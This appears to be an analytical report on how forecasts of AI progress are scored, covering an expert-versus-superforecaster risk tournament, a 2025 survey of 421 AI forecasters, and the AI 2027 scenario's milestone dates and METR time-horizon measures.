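The comparison also depends on what the institute means by the probability of "the achieved outcomes". A forecaster gives almost no probability to a score of exactly 87.3%, say, so the published figures must cover a range of scores. If the range was "this score or higher", the rule never penalised anyone for expecting too much, and a forecaster who was certain of a perfect score on every test would have come first. If the range was a band around the result, forecasters could lose by being too optimistic, and the width of the band would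 affect everyone's log score.

### An average that hides near-zero forecasts

The average probability that a group gave to what happened is a linear score, which rewards exaggeration. A group that gave 98.5% to one of the four AI results and 0% to the other three would average 24.6%, the same as the experts, but its log score would be infinitely bad.

Including the Olympiad question narrows the experts' lead in average probability but widens it on the log score. On the three tests alone, the superforecasters average 12.2% and the experts 30.0%, a gap of 17.8 points. Adding the Olympiad reduces the gap to 14.9 points, because both groups thought a gold medal so unlikely that their forecasts differed by only 6.3 points. On the log score, it raises the experts' average lead from 1.4 bits to 1.5, because their 8.6% forecast was 3.7 times the superforecasters' 2.3%. The four-question averages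 of 9.7% and 24.6% therefore understate how badly the superforecasters did on the most surprising result.

### What the other questions rewarded

The four AI results make up about a tenth of the 38 resolved questions, if all four are among them. The experts lead by a total of 6.0 bits on these four. The superforecasters could have cancelled that lead with an advantage of less than a fifth of a bit on each of the other 34 questions. A forecaster gains roughly that much over a rival by giving 90% rather than 80% to an outcome that occurs.

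The climate questions did favour the superforecasters. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50, so both groups were too optimistic, the experts more so. Both were also far too optimistic about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The machines captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. In tonnes, the experts' error was nearly twice as large. The groups look more alike when measured by ratio, since the superforecasters' median was 32 times the actual figure and the experts' was 60 times.

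In all of these examples, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did. They therefore scored better on hydrogen and carbon capture, where change was slow, and worse on AI, where it was fast. If the organisers had picked twenty questions about AI tests and four about green technology, the experts would probably have scored better overall, even if everyone had held the same beliefs. The equal scores accurately summarise performance on these 38 questions, but they are a poor guide to whose AI forecasts to trust.

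AI specialists count as experts on the AI questions and climate specialists on the climate questions, so an overall score for experts combines the records of several professions. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the AI specialists generally predicted somewhat earlier dates for AI abilities than the other participants did.

Whether forecasters underestimate or overestimate AI on a test can depend on the question they are asked. The tournament's participants underestimated AI on QuALITY. *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (elifland, 2022) asked Metaculus users about only the test's harder questions, with a penalty for wrong answers. The 36 forecasters overestimated AI, with a community forecast of 80.6 for the start of 2025 compared with a result of 69.7.

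### What standardising does to a large miss

Graders can't add an error in dollars per kilogram to an error in tonnes or to a Brier score, so they usually standardise each question separately. They subtract the average score of all participants on that question from each participant's score, then divide by the standard deviation. The result shows how much better or worse someone did than the others, in the same units for every question.

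Standardising scores removes errors that everyone shares. The average participant gets a zero on every question, whether everyone does terribly or everyone finds it easy. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but a comparison in standard deviations can't show that, because it only measures participants against each other.

Dividing by the standard deviation of scores on each question also limits how much one question can separate two groups. When the groups are the same size, their average scores can never be more than two standard deviations apart, because a larger gap between the groups also increases the standard deviation. Suppose every superforecaster had given the Olympiad gold medal, one of the largest surprises in the tournament, 2.3% and every expert 8.6%. Their Brier scores would differ by about 0.12, and the groups would be exactly two standard deviations apart. Suppose that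 on another question every superforecaster said 0.1%, every expert said 0.2%, and the event did not happen. The Brier scores would differ by only about 0.000003, but the groups would again be two standard deviations apart, so this negligible difference would count as much as the one on the Olympiad question.

With this method, the AI questions could hardly have changed the overall verdict. Even if the experts had led by the full two standard deviations on all four, the average over 38 questions would have moved by only 0.21 standard deviations, about the size of the largest gap the institute reported. The real lead must have been smaller, because the two groups' forecasts overlapped. However, the institute may have measured its gaps against the spread of participants' overall scores. The four questions could then count for more, because averages over many questions vary less between people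 than scores on single questions do.

The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for question difficulty in another project, ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with human forecasters. Its *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that ForecastBench penalizes poor forecasts less on hard questions and rewards good forecasts less on easy ones. This makes it possible to score forecasters against each other when they answered different questions, a comparison that Gneiting and Raftery had warned about. But the adjustment would also reduce the penalty for missing the Olympiad result, since nearly everyone missed it.

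### Simple rules that individuals did not beat

The tournament's individual forecasters did no better than two simple baselines, "no change" and an extension of the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly.

A "no change" rule is hard to beat on rare events, even for a perfect forecaster. If 20 independent events each have a 5% chance of happening, the perfect forecaster says 5% every time, while the rule gives 0%. There is a 36% chance that none of the events happens, and the rule then has the better Brier score, 0 against 0.0025. If exactly one happens, the perfect forecaster wins by the same small margin, 0.0475 against 0.05. On the log score, the rule's penalty is infinite if even one event happens. Losing to "no change" over a few fairly calm years is therefore weak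 evidence against people whose main task was to forecast disasters.

Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between the groups. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's forecast, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 84th on a bell curve. That gain is more than five times the largest gap between groups. Participants were also much more accurate than the educated members of the public the institute tested, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. But the median forecasts showed only weak signs of beating a forecast of no change, and no sign of beating one that extended the existing trend.

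Forecasters can do better against baselines on AI questions alone. Responding to a critic who had called its record on yes/no questions "near chance", Metaculus analysed all the AI forecasts on its site and found that they robustly beat naive baselines. It objected that its Brier score of 0.207 was clearly better than a coin flip's 0.25.

The Metaculus score of 0.207 beats a coin flip, but that is an easy baseline. If 29% of the questions resolved to yes, someone who knew only this and answered 29% to every question would also have scored about 0.207. The score therefore shows skill only if the share of yes resolutions was closer to half than 29%, or if the forecasters could not have known the share in advance. Metaculus adds that its forecasters did better on numeric questions, as measured by CRPS.

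### Accuracy now and risk in 2100

The tournament's main purpose was to find out whether good short-run forecasters held different views about long-run risk, and they did not. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. All correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The 38 questions therefore give little reason to prefer either the superforecasters' 1% estimate for extinction or the experts' 6%.

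This result can't rule out a link, since accuracy on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill and only some of those questions were about AI. A more basic problem is that participants agreed much more about near-term AI than about AI risk, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. If two people predict the same test scores for 2024 but disagree about 2100, the 2024 results can't show which of them is right under any scoring rule.

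Sarma and colleagues consider extending track records to long-run questions an open problem. They recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, partly to find early indicators of where AI abilities are heading. These tournaments would produce more scores, but researchers would still have to show that people who do well on the short-run questions are also better at judging the long-run ones.

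In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that, when participants were scored on how well they predicted each other's answers, those who did better in both groups gave lower estimates of risk. On that measure the optimists about humanity's survival looked more reliable, but the 2025 report, which scored forecasts against events, found no such advantage. One possible reason is that people tend to assume others think as they do. If most participants thought extinction unlikely, those who shared that view would have predicted the others' answers well without knowing any more about the risk.

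The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who writes about the dangers of superintelligent machines, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he affirms it, the experts gain 3.2 bits on the superforecasters, but if he doesn't, they lose 0.12 bits. The experts have the better expected log score if the true chance is above about 4%. Although its resolution depends on one person's statement, this question could separate the groups more than most of the 38 did.

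### A panel that predicts its own opinions

The institute's next project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys 339 experts about once a month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Some of its questions have no outside event to settle them. One describes slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asks what share of the panel will say, in December 2030, that each description comes closest to reality. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. LEAP's first report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and the institute corrected the wording after readers objected. The two differ because a panelist who is certain that progress will be slow may still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. Forecasters will score well on this question by predicting the panel's opinions, much as they did on the 2023 measure. In February 2026, Good Judgment,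 a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, made a related complaint about LEAP's fifth survey. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argued that the institute's summary of when superforecasters expect AI to beat them at forecasting left out the nuance in the full report.

On another LEAP question, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The most confident quarter of experts gave at least 81%, and the least confident quarter gave at most 30%. If such a solution comes by the deadline, the logarithmic penalty is 0.7 bits for the median expert, at most 0.3 for the most confident quarter and at least 1.7 for the least confident quarter. The penalty is the same however early the solution comes, so an expert who was sure of one in 2039 scores better than one who gave 60% and expected it much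 sooner.

| Rule | Verdict | What the rule rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised accuracy, 38 questions | all groups within 0.18 standard deviations | doing better than other participants on a mix of topics |
| Average probability, four AI results | experts 24.6%, superforecasters 9.7% | probability on what happened, with little extra penalty for near-zero forecasts |
| Log score, three AI tests | experts ahead by 1.2, 1.8 and 1.1 bits | expecting language models to improve fast |
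| Brier score, four AI results | experts 0.58, superforecasters 0.82 | the same, with a limit on the penalty |
| Point error, hydrogen and carbon capture | superforecasters nearer on both | expecting slow change |
| Comparison with "no change" and the trend | individuals did not beat either; the median forecast may have beaten "no change" | expecting little to happen |
| Predicting other participants' answers | better scores went with lower risk estimates | knowing what the others thought |

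## A survey of 421 forecasters on AI in 2025

AI Digest, which publishes demonstrations and explainers of AI progress, ran a survey with researchers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The survey covered only AI and looked one year ahead, whereas the risk tournament also covered hydrogen prices and pandemics, and its nearest deadline was two years away. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people responded between 30 November 2024, when the survey opened, and 20 January 2025, when it closed. Respondents forecast the best AI scores on five tests at the end of 2025, whether OpenAI would raise its own danger ratings in four areas, the combined revenue of three AI companies, and how many Americans would call technology the country's most important problem.

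### Who answered

AI Digest recruited respondents mostly through posts on X and its monthly newsletter. A few well-known AI researchers shared their own answers, which may have brought in some of their followers. Epoch AI, which wrote up the results with the organisers, reports that 73% of respondents had professional or academic experience in AI. Four in five of those had five years or less, so about 15% of all respondents had more than five years. Calculations in this section are this report's own unless a source is named.

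Half of the respondents to AI Digest's survey expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. In Grace's 2023 survey of AI researchers, those who answered with dates put it at about 2040. Three quarters of AI Digest's respondents saw more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. We can't infer from their results how well AI researchers in general forecast 2025.

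### The five test scores

RE-Bench, from the evaluation group METR, has seven open-ended machine learning problems, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip. A score of 0 matches the AI's starting code and 1 matches a human expert's solution, so an AI that beats the expert scores above 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from Python software projects. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld tests simple computer use, such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath has several hundred very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

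The table also includes revenue and public concern. Its last column gives the pace multiplier, which is the actual gain divided by the predicted gain. A figure above 1 means that the median respondent underestimated the gain.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Error of the median | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low | 1.1 |
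| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points too high | 0.8 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low | 1.7 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points too low | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low | 1.0 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | $14.4 billion too low | 2.3 |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 1.4 points too high | 0.1 |

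The median respondent expected every test score to rise, and every one did, which gives the median forecast a perfect score for direction. This isn't evidence of skill, because respondents were forecasting the best score so far, which can't fall.

If a forecast within ten points of the result counts as a hit, the median forecast hits two of the four tests scored in percentages. It would have hit three if Epoch AI had not revised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%. The revision doubled the median's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. The OSWorld test itself also varies over time, since its makers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live data from the web.

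Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters "were mostly right about benchmark scores", but a simple baseline did about as well. The baseline predicts the midpoint between each test's starting value and its maximum, which is 100% on four of the tests and about 1.82 on RE-Bench. This is the median of a flat forecast like the one compared with Steinhardt's. The table compares the baseline's errors with those of the median respondent and of a small crowd on Metaculus, where 8 to 15 people had answered each of the same five questions in the *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* by early 2025.

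| Forecast | RE-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Cybench | OSWorld | FrontierMath | Average of the four percentage tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey median | 0.03 | 7.1 | 20.0 | 12.6 | 0.7 | 10.1 |
| Metaculus | 0.12 | 8.4 | 11.7 | 1.8 | 25.0 | 11.7 |
| Halfway to the maximum | 0.08 | 3.4 | 14.5 | 10.4 | 10.3 | 9.6 |
| No change | 0.53 | 25.9 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 38.7 | 39.9 |

The halfway guess beats the median respondent on three of the five tests and on the average across all five. It would have done badly in a slow year, but the respondents could have done as well as they did by expecting AI to improve fast, with little knowledge of any particular test.

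The Metaculus crowd forecast higher scores than the survey median on the five tests, and four of the results were above that median. One of the four was FrontierMath, where the crowd's forecast of 65.7% was 25 points too high and the survey median missed by less than a point.

### A median between two mistakes

The FrontierMath forecast was the survey's most accurate, but its near-perfect median depended on when people happened to answer. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3 and reported a score of about 24% on the test, where the previous record was 2%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards. The published median of 40% combines the two groups. If the survey had opened a few weeks later, its median would have been around 50%, and the FrontierMath forecast would not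 have been unusually accurate.

The o3 result also raised the starting point for the halfway guess from 2% to 24%. The method then gives 62% for FrontierMath, which is 21 points too high, and its average error on the four percentage tests rises to 12.4 points. The 24% is a doubtful starting point because OpenAI measured it internally, while the final result came from Epoch AI's own evaluations. The best score Epoch AI recorded for o3 was 18.7%.

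Starting values affected other forecasts too. The organisers told respondents that the Cybench record was 35%, but learned later that a US government institute had already recorded 45% with OpenAI's o1 model, as Binksmith and colleagues acknowledge. If respondents had predicted the same gain of 27 points from 45%, they would have said 72% and halved their error. Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen respondents gave and suggests two other causes of the error. Some didn't extrapolate the existing trend at all, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because of the scrutiny that would follow.

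Respondents were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI finds slightly puzzling. This may be partly because some respondents reasoned from o3's reported score of 71.7%. Binksmith and colleagues didn't accept that score because o3 had five attempts at each problem and they allowed only one. Someone who started from about 72% and expected the usual rapid climb towards saturation would arrive at a forecast near 90%.

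The RE-Bench outcome of 1.13 comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, although the question asked about all seven. Epoch AI thinks that newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher if anyone had evaluated them. Early on, a commenter on a very small Manifold market on the same question, *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7*, was fairly sure that agents scoring above 0.8 existed, but not that anyone would test them.

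Other RE-Bench forecasts were further from the result. The Manifold market gave 20% to the range that contained the result, for a log score of 2.3 bits, and 59% to higher results. Ten people answered a February 2025 version from a Harvard student group, Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7* (2025). Their median was 1.45, and the middle half of their forecast ran from 1.2 to 1.65. They forecast too high, as did the larger survey's most optimistic respondents, some of whom predicted scores above the theoretical maximum of 1.82.

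### Revenue in dollars, ratios and growth rates

The survey defined annualized revenue as one month's revenue multiplied by 12. The median respondent expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. The forecast was $14.4 billion too low, but a grader who allowed a factor of two would count it as a hit, because the outcome was 1.9 times the forecast.

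If forecasts are judged on growth, the verdict depends on the starting value. Respondents expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold from the organisers' baseline of $4.7 billion, and it grew 6.5-fold. But the OpenAI part of that baseline dated from August 2024. Epoch AI puts revenue at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, and from that figure it grew about 4.8-fold in 2025. Planned Obsolescence raises the same doubt about the baseline.

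The fair comparison depends on how people reached their answers. Someone who thought "about 3.4 times as much" and multiplied the number on the page would have said $21.8 billion if the page had been up to date. The outcome was still $8.6 billion higher than that, but only 1.4 times as large. This adjustment doesn't apply to someone who had a dollar figure in mind. Respondents' written reasons are more consistent with the first approach, since Epoch AI found that many extrapolated growth of two or three times a year.

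Respondents may also have confused annualized revenue with the total for the year, which would be lower. Epoch AI checked the 33 written reasons and found that nine clearly referred to annualized revenue, two clearly referred to the full year and 22 were vague. Eli Lifland, one of the organisers, adds that anyone who multiplied the supplied figure would get the same answer either way. The confusion therefore probably explains little of the error. The Metaculus crowd forecast $16.3 billion, which was almost as far off.

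On public concern, by contrast, forecasters guessed too high. Gallup asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem, and forecasters predicted what percentage would say computers or advancing technology. The median forecast was 2%, and the outcome was 0.625%. That error of 1.4 points was smaller than on any of the percentage tests except FrontierMath, but the forecast was 3.2 times the actual figure, the worst ratio in the survey. A forecast of no change would have missed by less than 0.2 points.

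The outcome is an average over several months, and Epoch AI notes that it depends on which months are included. For December 2025 alone, Planned Obsolescence gives 1%. The median forecast was twice that figure, instead of three times the outcome, and a forecast of no change would have been half of it. Both are then off by a factor of two, and the forecast of no change does better only on point error.

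### OpenAI's danger ratings

OpenAI rated its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk under its 2023 safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Respondents estimated the probability that OpenAI would report a higher rating by the end of 2025.

| Area | Change needed | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | low to medium | 60% | yes | 0.16 | 0.74 bits |
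| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | medium to high | 30% | yes | 0.49 | 1.74 bits |
| Model autonomy | low to medium | 65% | yes | 0.12 | 0.62 bits |
| Persuasion | medium to high | 40% | void | none | none |

On the three questions with an outcome, the median forecast was on the right side of 50% twice. Its mean Brier score was 0.258 and its mean log score was 1.03 bits, both slightly worse than the 0.25 and 1 bit from answering 50% every time. Both scores were worse than that baseline because of the CBRN question, where the median was too far off for its mild confidence on the other two questions to make up for it.

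In April 2025 OpenAI adopted a new framework that dropped persuasion and narrowed the CBRN category to biological and chemical capabilities. In May, Binksmith and colleagues wrote that they would resolve the CBRN question as ambiguous, but they later resolved it as yes. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met the original standard because it could meaningfully help people with only basic training to create a threat. If the organisers had kept to their May plan, the median forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.14 and a log score of 0.68 bits over the two remaining questions, both comfortably better than a coin flip. Resolving persuasion as "no" because OpenAI never raised that rating would also have put the forecasters ahead of a coin flip, with a mean Brier score of 0.233 over four questions.

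These questions depended on what OpenAI chose to report as well as on what its models could do, and respondents worried about the company's incentives. *Predict 2025 AI capabilities by Sunday*, a January 2025 appeal for more respondents, remarked that AI might saturate the Cybench hacking test before OpenAI's board agreed to raise the cybersecurity rating to medium. But OpenAI raised both that rating and the autonomy rating before it changed its framework in April, and the Cybench record was still only 82% at the end of the year.

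### Ranges from the people who gave them

Respondents could add an 80% range to any numeric forecast. On each question, between 35% and 39% of those who answered gave a usable range. Epoch AI published the share of these ranges that contained the outcome.

| Question | People who answered | Usable ranges | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 378 | 146 | 87.0% |
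| RE-Bench | 380 | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 352 | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 353 | 132 | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 317 | 111 | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 345 | 130 | 70.0% |
| Revenue | 317 | 111 | 57.7% |

Overall, 702 of the 906 ranges (77.5%) contained the outcome, and the share for the five tests alone was 81.4%. These shares look close to perfect calibration, but the 906 ranges covered only seven outcomes, so overall coverage could easily have been much higher or lower in another year. Everyone who gave a range for revenue was forecasting the same number, and if they had all given the same range, the share would have been either 0% or 100%. The 57.7% on revenue doesn't by itself show that people were overconfident, since well-calibrated forecasters also get some questions wrong together.

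The ranges show that respondents were much less certain than the medians alone suggest. The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low, yet 70% of the people who gave ranges included the actual result of 82%. More than half of the ranges for revenue reached the actual figure of $30.4 billion, although the median forecast was barely half of that. On FrontierMath, the median was almost exact, but more ranges missed the result than on OSWorld, where the median was off by 12.6 points. This fits the split over o3, since some people who answered before the announcement probably gave ranges that ended well below 40%.

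The people who gave ranges chose to do extra work on an optional survey, so they were probably more interested than the rest and more used to thinking in probabilities. Their coverage may therefore be better than all 421 forecasters would have achieved.

### The leaderboard

The organisers ranked 413 respondents at ai2025.org. Lifland kept his own entry anonymous because he chose the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Neither that article nor Epoch AI's gives the formula. Scores run from about −6 to 2, higher is better, and the average is close to zero. Averages near zero are typical of scores that compare each person with the other participants, like the standardised scores in the risk tournament. Since most people gave no ranges, the method must have either used their single numbers or filled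 in a spread for them.

Three of the ranked respondents worked for the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario AI 2027 a few months later, and two others were already known as forecasters.

| Forecaster | Overall rank, of 413 | Rank among those who answered before or after o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra, AI forecasting researcher | 3rd | 1st or 2nd of 138 before |
| Jonas Vollmer, AI Futures Project | 10th | 8th of 275 after |
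| Peter Wildeford, regular top forecaster | 14th | not published |
| Thomas Larsen, AI Futures Project | 16th | 14th of 275 after |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | 41st | 8th of 138 before |

Cotra ranked first or second among the early respondents. Vollmer was 10th overall and 8th among the late respondents, so two early respondents finished above him. Cotra was one of them, since Planned Obsolescence dates her answers to 13 December, about a week before o3.

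The overall list favours people who answered late. If timing had made no difference, about 14 of the top 41 would have answered before o3, but only eight did. Kokotajlo, who answered before o3, is 31 places behind Vollmer, who answered after it, but each came eighth in his own group. Vollmer's eighth place is still better because his group was twice as large.

The three AI Futures Project forecasters all finished in the top tenth, which the organization attributes mostly to Cybench scores, which rose faster than the median respondent expected, and public concern, which rose more slowly. They did worst where they expected too much progress, Vollmer on SWE-bench Verified and Kokotajlo and Larsen on RE-Bench. Kokotajlo and Larsen would probably have ranked higher with the same forecasts if someone had tested more models on RE-Bench and found a higher score. Because the three are colleagues who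 had discussed AI's future at length, their good results are closer to the success of one shared view than to three independent successes. Cotra judged that she had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

### Near-term scores and the date of human-level AI

The respondents' median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2030. AI Futures Project says that forecasters being about right on test scores "would naively indicate" that AI is on track for that date. But the respondents who expected an early date did not forecast 2025 better than those who expected a later one. The inference would be stronger if they had.

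Epoch AI compared the two groups on the five tests. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014, and those who expected it later had +0.059. The p-value was 0.39, so if the groups were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 39% of the time. Calculating a range from that p-value shows that the results are compatible with anything from a lead of about 0.09 for the early group to a lead of about 0.24 for the late one. The survey therefore gives no reason to trust either group more, though it makes a very large difference in skill unlikely.

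That conclusion accounts only for variation among respondents, because the calculation takes the five test results as given. Those results tend to move together, and Epoch AI suggests that the tests may be measuring one underlying ability. If that ability grew at about the expected speed in a single year, both groups could look good, whereas a faster or slower year could have separated them.

The two groups' views were closer than the labels suggest. Half of all respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and another 40% expected it between then and 2040, so about four in five of the "late" group still expected it within 15 years. Few people who think it is many decades away took part, so it is unclear whether they would have done much worse on these questions or just as well.

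The early and late groups might have done equally well because people disagree about when human-level AI will arrive for reasons unrelated to next year's scores. The early group did forecast higher scores on tests such as FrontierMath. But Epoch AI points out that people who doubt that tests measure what matters can expect rapid gains on them and still think human-level AI is far off. It says this is where Lifland differs from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. RE-Bench shows why the doubt is reasonable. Its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves many tasks running in parallel and millions of lines of code.

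Revenue seems a better test of that disagreement, since customers pay for usefulness. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has written that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The revenue result counts against his claim about usefulness, because it exceeded what even this unusually optimistic crowd expected. But Epoch AI's comparison of the two groups left out revenue, so there is no published evidence on which of them came closer to $30.4 billion. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports a much smaller miss for the AI 2027 scenario, which predicted $18 billion for OpenAI alone, when the actual figure was about $20 billion.

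The two groups may also have had slightly different events in mind. Binksmith and colleagues asked for the year when AI would do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people, which excludes physical work. Epoch AI describes the question as covering every task, apparently including robotics. A respondent who read it that way would have given a later date without being any less optimistic about software.

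AI Digest repeated the survey for 2026, with questions on test scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work, and closed it on 25 January. The organisers published an update in May 2025, but no interim results for 2026 seem to have appeared, and the questions resolve at the end of December. One new question does not have the 100% ceiling that made many of the 2025 forecasts look close. It is about how quickly METR's "time horizon" will double. The time horizon is the length of programming task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI completes half the time. In early 2026 the traders on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* put the median at just under four months. The answer depends on METR being able to measure the horizon, and Planned Obsolescence warned that METR would have to create new tasks to measure one of 24 hours accurately.

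| Rule | Verdict on the median forecast | What the rule rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Direction, five tests | 5 of 5 right | nothing, since a record can't fall |
| Point error, four percentage tests | 10.1 points on average, against 9.6 for a halfway guess | expecting fast progress in general |
| Within ten points, same tests | 2 of 4 | the result that the organisers settled on for OSWorld |
| Revenue, in dollars | $14.4 billion too low | a high absolute figure |
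| Revenue, as a ratio | outcome 1.9 times the forecast | the right order of magnitude |
| Revenue, as growth | 3.4-fold predicted; 6.5-fold from the supplied baseline, 4.8-fold from the corrected one | a good growth rate, if the baseline is right |
| Public concern | 1.4 points too high, or 3.2 times the outcome | in points, any small number |
| Side of 50%, three risk ratings | 2 of 3 right | mild confidence in a higher rating |
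| Brier score, same ratings | 0.258, against 0.25 for a coin flip | avoiding one confident mistake |
| 80% ranges | 57.7% to 87.0% contained the outcome | wide ranges from the minority who gave them |
| Leaderboard score, early against late dates for human-level AI | no clear difference (p = 0.39) | forecasting five related tests one year ahead |

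## The AI 2027 scenario and the pace of progress

Two of the forecasters who did well in the 2025 survey, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, also worked on *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story and published that April. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain has AI systems that take over its programming and then its research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. The story has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race. It also gives many figures for specific dates, covering test scores, revenue, company valuations and computing power. *AI 2027* states that its goal was predictive accuracy, and that being concrete meant describing only one of many possible futures.

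The AI 2027 scenario gives no probabilities, so the Brier score, the log score and CRPS can't grade it. The AI 2027 team instead uses the pace multiplier, the ratio of actual to predicted progress. A multiplier of 0.5 means that progress is half as fast as the scenario predicted. Calculations in this section are this report's own unless a source is named.

### Storyline dates and median dates

In the storyline, a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, defines one as an AI that can do the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

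*AI 2027* depicts faster progress than most of its authors expected. They explained in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. Scott Alexander, a co-author, had already written this at launch in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. While they were writing, Kokotajlo's median for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, had moved from 2027 to 2028. Others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. They kept the story in 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

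FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting group that co-wrote the timelines supplement, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

The AI 2027 team has since revised its dates several times and changed the milestones. An "Automated Coder" is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A "superhuman AI researcher" is the equivalent for research as a whole. The table includes medians from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August.

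| Published | Whose date | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | storyline | superhuman coder | March 2027 |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median | intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland's median | superhuman coder | 2030 |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo's median | Automated Coder | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median | Automated Coder | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo's median | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
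| August 2026 | Lifland's median | Automated Coder | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | all authors of that month's update | superhuman AI researcher | probably 2027 |

Someone grading "the AI 2027 forecast" by date error therefore has to pick one of these. If the superhuman coder arrived in mid-2028, the storyline would be about 1.3 years too early, while the median from Lifland, who co-wrote the storyline, would be about two years too late. The storyline would have the smaller error if the milestone arrived before about November 2028.

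Since August, the forecasts have been conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow development, the forecasts can't be scored.

### Measuring AI by the length of a task

Some of the scenario's predictions concern METR's time horizon, which METR reports at 50% and 80% success rates. An AI with an 80% horizon of one hour succeeds at about 80% of the tasks that take a human expert an hour, though the AI may finish much sooner.

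METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR estimates how long an expert needs for each of a set of software tasks, then has the AI attempt them. It fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that gives the AI's chance of success at each task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%.

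If t is the time an expert needs for a task and h is the 50% horizon, the success curve can be written as P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b), where b > 0 sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for P = 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/b). The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if b is 1, and a sixteenth if b is 0.5. AI 2027 graded its scenario on the 80% horizon.

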